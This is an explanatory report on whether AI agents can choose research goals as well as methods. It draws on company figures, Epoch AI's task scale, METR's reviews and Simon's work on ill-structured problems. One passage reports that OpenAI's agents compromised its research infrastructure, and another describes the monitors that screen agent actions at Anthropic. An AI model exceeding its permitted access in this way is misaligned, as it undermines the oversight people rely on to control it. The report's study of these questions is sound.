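# Choosing research goals and choosing methods: how far judgement over goals remains a gap in AI agents

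## What does it mean to supply a goal and leave the method to an AI system?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), written for the research institute Epoch AI, uses the term to cover the work tasks of AI researchers and engineers, but not neighbouring work such as chip design. Those tasks range from writing code and monitoring training runs to deciding what to study next. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can run code, use tools and keep working for hours without human input. Agents now do a large share of these tasks at the leading companies, but people still mostly decide what the work is for.

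A research goal is what a piece of research should find out or achieve, and setting one includes deciding that the research is worth doing. A method is the series of steps someone chooses to reach a goal that is already set. A manager who gives an agent a goal and lets it choose the method cares about the result, not how the agent gets it. How much this leaves the agent to decide depends a great deal on the goal.

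Interest in the division between goals and methods comes largely from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the end point as a system that can do this fully autonomously. Anthropic says that it has not reached that point, that the outcome is not inevitable, and that what is still missing is the ability to choose goals.

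### Three tasks and what each one hands over

Anthropic divides the work of building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. In engineering, the company says, people can give Claude an underspecified problem, which has a stated aim but no settled requirements or route. They supply the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". In research, Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But in both kinds of work, "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to use judgement to choose goals.

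The claim about engineering is stronger than the one about research. Specifying an experiment well already involves choosing much of the method, so carrying it out well is a narrower achievement than working out a fix independently. Anthropic also describes a research project in which agents designed the experiments themselves, but its general statement about research covers only carrying them out.

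The company uses the way its own staff progress to explain what it means by choosing goals. A newcomer is asked to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience is asked to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

With the export button, another person has noticed the fault, judged it worth an hour of someone's time, and left a test that anyone can apply by pressing the button and seeing whether a file appears. That person delegates only the diagnosis and the repair. The slow network job leaves more to the engineer, who has to decide what to measure, which explanations to check first, and when the evidence is good enough to stop looking. Whoever assigned the job has still decided that slowness is a problem and that it deserves attention this week ahead of other problems.

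A team planning its next quarter has no fault report to start from. It needs some view of what users want, what it is good at, what it can afford and what it exists to do. It can't run a test to check whether the plan is right. It finds out months later whether the plan succeeded, and it never learns what the rejected options would have brought.

According to Anthropic, Claude handles the middle kind of task well. The company's example is a routine upgrade after which tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash. While the crashes were still going on, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, until it had isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to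 three days. Anthropic picked this case to make a point, so it doesn't show how often such work succeeds. It does show an agent choosing its own method, since no one told Claude where to look and the goal of stopping the crashes was clear without being stated.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar distinction. It announced that the company had reached its target of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. It added that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote. Fortune (2026) reported the sentence about priorities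 as OpenAI taking care to stress that humans remain in charge.

That is a fair reading. Anthropic's statement describes how well Claude would choose, while OpenAI's describes who does the choosing. OpenAI's statement would still be true if its models were very good at setting priorities but nobody let them do it.

### A goal at one level is a method at the next

Whether a task counts as a goal or a method depends on where one stands in the chain of reasons for doing it. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* opens with arts that serve other arts, such as bridle-making, which serves riding, which in turn serves the general's strategy. Herbert Simon built a theory of administration on the same structure. Simonsen (1994), in *Herbert A. Simon*, a lecture note on Simon's *Administrative Behavior*, quotes the theory's core idea that people arrange goals in a hierarchy, where each level is an end for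 the levels below and a means for the levels above.

Suppose an AI company wants its model to do better at long tasks, because customers want agents that can work through the night. Its researchers suspect that in training runs on long tasks, the error measure keeps jumping and the runs never recover, so they set out to reduce this instability. One possible cause is the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers after each batch of data. One of its settings controls how large each adjustment is. Somebody decides to try a smaller value, and then somebody has to write the script that launches the test.

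| Decision | What it serves | Rivals at the same level | Who could make it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model better at long tasks | The company's plans for its products and research | A cheaper model; a safer one; a new product | Senior staff. An agent can draft options, but Anthropic reports large gaps in this kind of choice |
| Reduce training instability | Better performance on long tasks | Better practice tasks; a better memory for the agent | A research lead. An agent could make the case from the training logs |
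| Test one optimiser setting | Less instability | Filter the data; change the numerical precision | A researcher or an agent |
| Write the script | The test | Adapt an old script; use another library | An agent, with a check on the result |

The last column is an estimate based on what the companies have said, and no one has measured it for a case like this. The middle rows are the uncertain ones.

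An engineer who asks for the script and a director who asks for a better model can both truthfully report that a human chose the goal and the agent found the method. But the engineer's agent decided almost nothing of consequence, while the director's agent decided which problem to attack, how to attack it and when to give up. Anyone weighing such a claim has to ask at which row the person stopped deciding.

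Results at the bottom of the table can also change decisions higher up. Suppose the smaller setting makes no difference, and neither do the next three values. At some point a sensible researcher stops adjusting the optimiser and suspects the data. After a few more failures, she may conclude that instability was never what held the model back on long tasks, and that the whole line of work should end. Each of these low-level results has led to a decision about a goal. The researchers Owen interviewed said that an unexpected result or a bug in the middle of an experiment sets off a new round of hypotheses and tests, and that the outcome sometimes bears on the question the project started from. A person who chooses the goal at the start of the week and doesn't check back until the end therefore leaves many decisions about goals to whoever does the work in between.

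According to Simonsen, Simon thought that a hierarchy of means and ends hides the comparison between alternatives, fails to separate questions of fact from questions of value, and gives too little attention to time. All three reservations apply to the table. Work on instability uses computing power that another team wanted. "Better at long tasks" mixes a prediction about what customers will pay for with a view about what the company ought to make. And a goal that made sense in January may be pointless by June because a competitor has published the answer.

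### Deliberating about ends

In the classical text on the subject, Aristotle appears to place goals outside deliberation: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work backwards through the means until they reach something they can do immediately. Aristotle compared this to analysing a geometrical construction, where the last step of the analysis is the first step in drawing the figure. If a step proves impossible, for example because it needs money that nobody can raise, they give up the search. This is a good description of an agent that receives a goal and plans backwards from it.

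Instrumentalism, as Fehige (2001) defines it in *Instrumentalism*, is the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Anthropic's phrase "performance gap" still makes sense under this doctrine for most goals, because they are also means to higher goals. In the table, reducing instability is an end for the person testing settings and a means for the director, so an instrumentalist can call it a good or bad choice. The doctrine denies that one answer can be more rational than another only at the top, where the question is what the company or its research is for. Whether the doctrine is right is an old and open dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists among the field's large questions whether the norms of practical reason allow critical reflection on our ends or are exclusively instrumental.

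Several philosophers, including Aurel Kolnai in "Deliberation Is of Ends", have answered that people deliberate about ends all the time, because most ends are vague at first. Wiggins (1976), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguished two relations that the word "means" covers. In one, the means brings about an end that is already clear, as when someone takes a drug to stop pain. In the other, what a person chooses is part of what achieving the end consists in. Someone who wants to give a friend a good send-off has to work out what a good send-off for this friend would be, which settles the end itself. On Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, finding and specifying the end is an intellectual problem and a task for practical wisdom.

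Henry Richardson developed this into a theory. His dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that a person can rationally make an end more concrete before acting on it. How to do so depends partly on the person's other ends, some of which may conflict with it, and the hard part is to avoid specifying it arbitrarily. *Practical reasoning about final ends* later explored how groups of people might deliberate about their ends in the same way. Some scholars of Aristotle think this line of interpretation misreads him. In their view, he held that nature gives human beings their ends and that people deliberate only about matters they have a say in, so individuals can reflect on their ends but not deliberate about them. This report does not need to settle the dispute, because the observation about vague ends does not depend on Aristotle having made it.

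The director's request doesn't specify which long tasks the model should get better at, or how long they are. It also doesn't specify whether one success in two attempts is good enough or the customer needs nineteen in twenty, or whether the company would accept a model that works longer but is harder to supervise. In an AI laboratory the answers usually take the form of a test suite and a score, and whoever writes the suite decides what "better" means. If an agent writes it, the agent has chosen part of the goal, even though a person made the request. Anthropic's formula, in which humans supply the goal and Claude the method, leaves out this step in between, where someone has to specify an underspecified goal before the problem can be solved.

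### Simon's ill-structured problems

Half a century ago Simon asked whether computers could cope with problems of this kind. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed the marks that people had proposed for a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
- The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between.
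- It can represent the possible moves from one state to another.
- It can represent whatever it may learn about the problem along the way.
- Where the problem involves acting on the world, its picture of what each action does is accurate.
- All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and searching.

An ill-structured problem is one that lacks some of these. Simon thought the boundary was vague and that hardly any problems were well structured. Even chess doesn't qualify in practice, because no player can compute the best move, though one exists in principle. Players use an approximate score instead, and each reply from the opponent changes the problem. He wrote that problems as the world presents them are ill structured, and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. He saw some merit in the complaint that much of the effort goes into this preparation.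 But he objected to the claim that all the real problem solving happens there, because a second task of a familiar type would then be no problem at all.

Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, which leaves almost everything else open. The architect fills in the rest from memory as the work goes on. Thinking about the heating, for example, brings to mind winter temperatures and the choice of fuels. At any moment the architect is working on a fairly clear small problem, while the design as a whole stays unclear until late. Simon called this well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. He found the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord set the speed, range and armour in general terms, and about fourteen departments worked out the rest, each handling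 a manageable part.

Anthropic's two extremes fit this scheme well. The company gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Running time and the checks provide a definite test of success. Deciding what to build next quarter has no such test and no fixed list of options. Simon also described a parallel to Anthropic's ladder of seniority. He observed that the more distinguished an architect is, the less anyone expects the client to supply the constraints.

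Simon concluded that there was no reason to suppose AI would need new and unknown concepts to work in such domains. Some later cognitive scientists disagreed and argued that the two kinds of problem really do differ. The ability of 2026's agents to fill in a vague brief looks like evidence for Simon. But his examples of design all start from a commission, such as a client who wants a house or a First Sea Lord who wants a battleship. The paper is much more help in understanding how an architect turns "a house" into drawings than in deciding whether the client should build one at all.

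### Who may choose, who can choose, and for whose sake

People may mean any of three things by a gap between humans and AI systems in choosing research goals, and the evidence for each is different.

Authority over goals concerns who may decide them. Simonsen quotes Simon's definition of authority as the power to make decisions that guide the actions of another. The subordinate adopts a general rule of letting the superior's decision settle his own choice, without asking each time whether the decision was good. OpenAI's sentence about priorities refers to this kind of authority. A company can quickly reassign it by rewriting its procedures, and no measurement of a model's ability will show who holds it.

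Judgement over goals is the ability to decide well which problems to take up, continue or drop. Anthropic reports a gap in this ability. Authority to make these decisions often does not match ability. A laboratory could let an agent pick its own experiments overnight because nobody is awake to pick them, whether or not it picks well. The same laboratory could have people set its yearly priorities long after a model had become better at planning.

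Choosing a research goal also raises the question of whose values the choice serves. Simon held that decisions rest on premises of fact and premises of value. In his example of a park foreman, which Simonsen repeats, the facts are budgets, working methods and costs, and the values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation, which come from legislators and society. The foreman may be excellent at his job without having chosen any of those values. Simon thought that people who work in an organisation come to substitute its objectives for their own when they decide on its behalf. An agent that picked research goals would also need to get value premises from its instructions, its training or its own reading of what the company is for. It might then choose problems that are fruitful by every technical standard but serve aims its employer never held, or aims its employer holds and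 the public does not. OpenAI touches on the public's interest when it says that whether and how to continue towards recursive self-improvement must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices.

Aristotle already distinguished the last two. He wrote that a choice is good only if the reasoning is true and the desire is right. An agent could meet either condition without meeting the other.

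Experiments can test ability, up to a point. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a short summary of Simon's ideas, assigns "what" decisions to the top of an organisation and "how" decisions to the bottom. It adds that people can validate a choice of means by evidence, but a choice of ends only by fiat or consensus. That last claim is too pessimistic for most research goals, because they are themselves means to something else. A laboratory can find out whether steadier training improved performance on long tasks, but two equally able planners with different values could disagree forever about whether long tasks were the right thing to want.

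### What goes into research taste

Researchers often call this ability "taste", a term that covers more than choosing goals. Anthropic describes research taste and judgement as a human advantage for now, and includes in it choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust, and recognising when an approach is leading nowhere. Elsewhere in the same piece it raises the question of which experiments are worth running, a judgement that belongs with the others. People who have one of these skills do not always have the rest. For example, many good referees quickly find flaws in other people's results but have never had an idea worth testing.

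In research, the choice of problem takes the longest to show any sign of whether it was right, and it also matters the most. One of Owen's interviewees called it high leverage, because a dull or unimportant topic makes the rest of the project less valuable.

The choice of experiments is far easier to test than the choice of goals, because the goal is already set and results often come back within hours or days. Anthropic has compared its models' suggested next steps with those of its researchers. A good score on such a comparison is evidence that a model can judge what to do next in an investigation, but not that it can judge whether the investigation was worth starting.

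Judging which results to trust has become more important now that agents run experiments. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, quotes a researcher on how hard this is. When an agent tries to implement a method from a paper and reports failure, it is difficult to tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. Wrongly blaming the method can lead researchers to abandon a good idea and never return to it.

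Recognising a dead end draws on the other three, since it takes confidence in a run of negative results, a sense of whether any remaining experiment could change the conclusion, and some idea of how else the time could be spent. It counts as judgement over goals when one gives up on the whole instability project, but giving up on an optimiser setting is only a decision about method.

### What researchers expected in 2024

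Owen's interviews are now dated, but they are still useful because they record where people in the field drew the line before agents could do much. He spoke for an hour each with eight AI researchers and engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects. Half of them had helped to develop large language models at leading laboratories or in the main open-source efforts. Eight people are too few for a survey, but the interviews show the reasoning behind their predictions.

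Six of the eight participants stressed the importance of planning and creating hypotheses within a project, though they described these as taking little time compared with coding and debugging. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that agents would be writing code and running experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two expected little effect on AI R&D, and one participant named a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent as an extremely optimistic upper bound. The other four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks.

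Owen reported that the participants saw writing prototypes and debugging as easier to automate than analysing results or high-level planning, which covers research directions and ideas for improving systems. It was unclear how hard detailed experiment planning would be to automate, because the participants could not agree on how formulaic it was. Owen noted that some delegation already happens at this level, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea. The participants named reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty as obstacles.

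Two participants had a different doubt, about whether goals and methods can be separated so cleanly. Researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results and form the next hypothesis. One participant said that in work nobody has done before, writing the code yourself and seeing every decision you have to make is part of doing the research well. If that is right, people who leave the method to an agent may slowly get worse at choosing goals. There is a hint of this in Anthropic's account, which quotes an employee who realises, on days when everything breaks, that they no longer know what they have been doing.

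The eight participants' predictions about the order in which tasks would be automated have held up well, but they were less accurate about where the difficulty would begin. To illustrate open-ended planning, one participant imagined telling an agent that a model's score of 75 per cent on some test was unacceptable, that it must reach 80, and that the agent should work out how. The participant expected such tasks to be harder to automate, and Owen listed this among the obstacles. Less than two years later, Anthropic was describing work of this kind, where a person states only the target, as something its engineers could hand over. In the participant's example, a person had still chosen the test and decided that 75 was not good enough.

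## What do AI companies' own records show about who sets the goals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how their staff use AI agents, which can be compared with their statements about goals and methods. However, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says public evidence on the automation of AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The companies decide what to count, and methods are usually easier to count than goals, because methods leave records such as code written, experiments run and tasks finished, while a decision about a goal may leave one line in a chat message or no record at all.

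### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Both companies rely on the same tool to sort their figures. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) borrows an idea from labour economics. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States by their tasks and skills, and economists use it to estimate which jobs AI might change. It is too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does all day. Epoch's three authors therefore drew up a finer list for AI R&D alone, with over sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI summarises the categories like this:

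- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training runs, test runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
- Analyze: experiments, models, deployment and outside work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Judgement over goals belongs mainly under Decide, although it draws on the other categories. A researcher is analysing when she concludes from a set of failed runs that the optimiser was not the problem, and deciding when she ends the project an hour later. The authors tried to divide tasks that call for taste more finely, because people disagree about them. One such task is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text.

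The authors also rated how much they thought current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5, and published the ratings in a companion document. They call the ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that such posts give the authors' views, not necessarily the institute's. The scale has had more influence than the ratings, and Anthropic has adopted it, labelling the levels AL0 to AL5. The right-hand column below applies the scale to the earlier example of a research lead deciding whether to continue work on training instability.

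| Level | What AI does with the task | Illustration: should the instability project continue? |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | The research lead decides without AI |
| AL1 | Marginal help, such as looking things up or polishing text | An agent tidies the wording of her memo |
| AL2 | Speeds up or improves parts; a person drives and reviews everything | An agent summarises the results so far and she checks the summary |
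| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction; a person still makes the calls | An agent costs the options she has listed and she weighs them |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | An agent reviews the project and recommends ending it; she reads the case and approves |
| AL5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | An agent ends the project and gives its computing power to another |

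The step from AL4 to AL5 matters more for a decision than for a piece of code. Someone who approves a finished script has handed over almost all the work, while someone who approves a recommendation to end a project has still formally made the decision. How much that approval matters depends on whether the person ever rejects a recommendation, which the scale does not record.

### OpenAI's count of what its agents write

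OpenAI's September 2026 figures show how quickly its researchers took up agents. The figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The median researcher made modest use of agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour.

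OpenAI then used Epoch's taxonomy to sort the tokens its coding agents produced. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Every kind of research activity grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring runs increased notably, while high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens.

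Fortune reported this as showing that planning is a minimal share of the work researchers hand off. That goes further than the data, because token counts measure how much agents write. A sentence that ends a three-month project might take twenty tokens, while the script for one small test takes thousands. Agents could make half of a laboratory's decisions about what to study, and planning would still be a small share of their output if they also wrote the code.

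The small share also doesn't show that the agents plan badly. If a research lead never asks an agent what to study next, the agent produces no planning tokens, even if it would have answered well. Some decisions may also be counted in other categories. An agent that watches a training run, stops it when the error measure jumps and restarts it with a smaller setting has decided what to do next, but a classifier could reasonably label everything it wrote as monitoring. The token count is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities, but also with several other arrangements.

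OpenAI's figures on human intervention are more informative about who is directing the work. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. (Fortune interpreted the hours as the agents' own working time.) Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

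The classifier could score only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This excludes most choices of research goal, because nobody knows for months whether those were right. The count also treats all interventions alike, so correcting a file path counts the same as telling the agent that it is investigating the wrong question, though only the latter would be evidence of a gap in judgement. A company that already runs a classifier on the sessions could sort interventions by type with modest extra work, and the results would be much more direct evidence about who sets the goals than the token count is.

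OpenAI says that the easiest indicators to gather are hard to interpret, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. That prediction suggests studying the researchers instead of the agents. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes how researchers spend their time among its proposed measures. If researchers came to spend most of the week choosing between projects, that would be a sign that they still set the goals but had left the choice of methods to agents.

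### How Anthropic's R&D Automation Index works

In September 2026 Anthropic published Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI R&D AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where computing power goes. For the first of these the company built a prototype that it calls the R&D Automation Index. The procedure was roughly this:

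1. Anthropic sampled its staff in July 2026 and compiled a list of about 15,000 tasks that they work on.
2. It organised the tasks under 542 nodes, which group similar work.
3. One Claude model, acting as a researcher, gathered evidence on how much of the work AI was doing. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence came from internal records, including messages on Slack.
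4. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, assigned a level on Epoch's scale.

By this measure, Claude "leads" the 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D that was at AL4 in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. None of the work was at AL5. Mint reports that over 90 per cent had reached AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3, where AI does large parts of the work under close direction.

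Because Claude was rating Claude here, Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its staff. Claude chose exactly the same level as a staff member 59 per cent of the time, while two staff members chose the same level 35 per cent of the time. A rater who stays near the middle of a scattered group will match the others more often than they match each other. Suppose half the staff rate a task AL3, a quarter rate it AL2 and a quarter rate it AL4. Two of them picked at random will match 37.5 per cent of the time, while a judge that always answers AL3 will match a staff member half the time.

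The 35 per cent figure is more worrying. If staff had used the levels in the same proportions as the index, two people assigning them at random would have matched nearly half the time. Staff matched less often than that, so unless the check covered an unusual mix of tasks, they must have spread their answers over the scale more widely than Claude did. They evidently do not share a clear idea of where "close direction" stops and "a high-level request" begins, and the 26 per cent depends on that line. The rise since February is more reliable. A judge that is too generous would tend to be so for both months, and the unclear line alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from less than 1 per cent to 26.

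### Leading the work without choosing it

In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The word, which many headlines repeated, sounds as if Claude sets the direction, but someone else writes the prompt. A company could therefore reach 100 per cent at this level (AL4) with people still choosing every goal. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent chiefly measures how far Anthropic's staff have stopped specifying methods.

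Deciding what to work on is, however, one of Epoch's own categories. Claude could reach AL4 on those tasks too, by drafting the quarter's priorities for a manager to approve, and that would be evidence about goals. But a single percentage for all AI R&D can't show it. If these decisions made up 5 per cent of the work, the index could reach 95 per cent without AI contributing to any of them. Tracking the level for the Decide tasks alone over several editions would show whether AI's part in these decisions is growing.

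The index also does not measure how ambitious the requests are. The engineer who asks for a script and the director who asks for a better model may both have handed over a task at AL4. If Anthropic's staff moved from requests like the engineer's to requests like the director's over a year, Claude would be making far more of the decisions about what to investigate, but the AL4 share might hardly change. This seems to be the index's most serious fault as a measure of who sets goals, and a breakdown by category would not fully fix it.

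Only the top level of the scale, AL5, explicitly includes choosing the problem. In Mint's account of Anthropic's definition, an AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what it required, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. This definition combines the ability to find good problems with the absence of human approval, so a model with excellent judgement would stay at AL4 for as long as the company using it insisted on approving its work. Since people at Anthropic are still involved in every area measured, the lack of any area at AL5 reflects who has authority there and doesn't show whether Claude is good at choosing problems.

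People can't be making the small decisions, though. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead, more than a billion in the month, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to humans. The monitors look for threats and for worrying behaviour that builds up gradually, so they wouldn't normally stop an agent from abandoning a promising line of experiments too early, which isn't dangerous. At this scale, agents now largely decide their own next steps, whether or not anyone has established that they are good at it.

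### What the allocation of computing power reveals

A laboratory's use of its processors is a better record of its goals than the text its agents write, because no experiment can run without computing power. OpenAI's September post describes a small natural experiment. On 20 July the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical capabilities for cyberattack, it restricted work on Astra further. In the following week the processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop.

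OpenAI's explanation, supported by anecdotes from staff, is that researchers found other uses for the machines. The company limited one line of work, and within days its researchers had taken up other work. This is good evidence that people had authority over both the pause and what replaced it. The allocation figures don't show whether anyone asked an agent what to run instead.

Anthropic's figures also leave it unclear who set the goals. Mint reports that in one week of July, about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI R&D went to safety work, but for AI-driven R&D the share was about 12 per cent. This difference doesn't show that the agents prefer safety research, because staff who work on safety may delegate more readily, or safety research may contain more tasks that agents do well. A record of computing power shows which goals received it, but finding out who set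 those goals would require tracing each allocation back to the person or agent who proposed it.

### Success at open-ended tasks

One figure in Anthropic's June report seems closer to measuring the ability to choose goals. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 points from six months earlier.

The rise is some evidence that Claude has become better at filling in the details of a vague request, which settles part of the goal. It doesn't show whether the request was worth making, because success here means that Claude achieved what somebody wanted, even if the idea was bad. The mix of tasks may also have shifted, since people learn which jobs an agent can handle and phrase their requests accordingly. Such a shift can't easily account for a 50-point rise, but makes it hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the model.

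### Who decides what in a coding session

The most direct evidence on how people and AI agents divide decisions comes from outside the laboratories' own research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. It separated planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude most of the execution decisions.

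Counting decisions avoids the problem with counting tokens, because a short decision counts as much as a long one. The result also fits the formula that humans supply the goal and Claude the method, across a very large number of ordinary users. But a session usually starts with a user's request, so the user has made the first and biggest planning decision before Claude does anything. The finding describes how people use the tool and doesn't establish what would happen if they asked Claude which program to write. "What to do" within a session also includes much that a research laboratory would call method, such as whether to fix one bug before another.

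The study also found that Claude does more work per instruction when the person giving it has more expertise in the subject. One plausible reason is that experts specify more of the goal. For example, a beginner might ask why the numbers look wrong, while a specialist who has already ruled out other explanations might ask for a test of whether duplicated data caused a drop in accuracy. If so, knowledge of the field becomes more valuable to the person giving instructions as the agent improves, at least until the agent can work out the unstated parts of the goal itself. It would also make the worry that Owen's interviewees raised in 2024 more pressing, since researchers who stop doing the detailed work may lose the knowledge they need to give good instructions.

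### Asking the staff, and asking outsiders

Anthropic also polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview, a Claude model, increased their output about fourfold. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks this estimate is somewhat too high. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that its research as a whole was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Both estimates can be right, because a person may produce far more code and documents without the research advancing in proportion.

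METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, had already objected to this kind of evidence. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated estimates (ones that are about right on average) from surveys like the one Anthropic used. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI R&D could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

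The objection about surveys applies even more strongly to opinions about judgement over goals. An engineer who overestimates how much time Claude saves could in principle find out by timing herself, but a research lead who thinks Claude's suggestions for new projects are poor will not pursue them, so she never learns which would have worked. Her low opinion might be correct, but her ordinary work would not show her if it were wrong. Staff could also be too generous, approving a fluent proposal from Claude that they would have rejected from a colleague whose reasoning they could question in person.

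METR, an outside group, has since examined much more than the surveys. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it access to internal data and let it interview employees. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company provided the data over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR warned that the acceleration it found might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messy tasks that are harder to define. Choosing a research goal is among the messiest tasks, so the acceleration may not extend to it.

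ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. His summary doesn't specify whether those contributions are choices of direction, technical ideas or something else. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact anything that was not public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but says that publishing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

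## Do models choose better next steps than human researchers?

Company records mostly show who makes the decisions at a laboratory, but Anthropic's June report also includes a test of how well its models would make some of them. The test measures next-step judgement, the skill of choosing what to do next in an investigation that already has a goal.

### 129 detours

Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were working on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it identified a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track, for a total of 129 moments. It then gave various Claude models only the work from before the detour and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed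 the better next step.

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model does badly on a benchmark. She suspects the wording of the prompts and spends two hours rewriting them before she notices that the scoring script cuts long answers short. The test would give a model everything up to the point where she started rewriting the prompts. If the model proposed reading a few of the failed answers first, a judge that knew about the script would presumably prefer that to her choice.

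Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. The rate was 55 per cent for Opus 4.6, 59 per cent for Opus 4.7 and, in April 2026, 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's chart also shows a practical ceiling, the score of an "ideal" answer by a model that could see the whole session, including the end.

In a footnote, Anthropic reports running the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, to check whether the Claude judge was biased towards Claude's answers. A judge that simply favoured those answers would prefer them here too, but it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

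### How often a model would win across a whole session

Anthropic gives no margins of error or overall win rate, so the calculations below are not the company's. The 95 per cent margin of error on 64 per cent of 129 moments is about 8 points, which puts the true figure for moments like these between 56 and 72 per cent. The margin is wider if several of the moments came from the same researcher or project. The margin on the control set is about 7 points.

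Neither percentage is the model's win rate over a typical session, because a typical session contains both kinds of moment. Let q be the share of moments at which the researcher's move is strong, and treat all the others as detours. The share that the model wins is then

0.64 × (1 − q) + 0.20 × q = 0.64 − 0.44q

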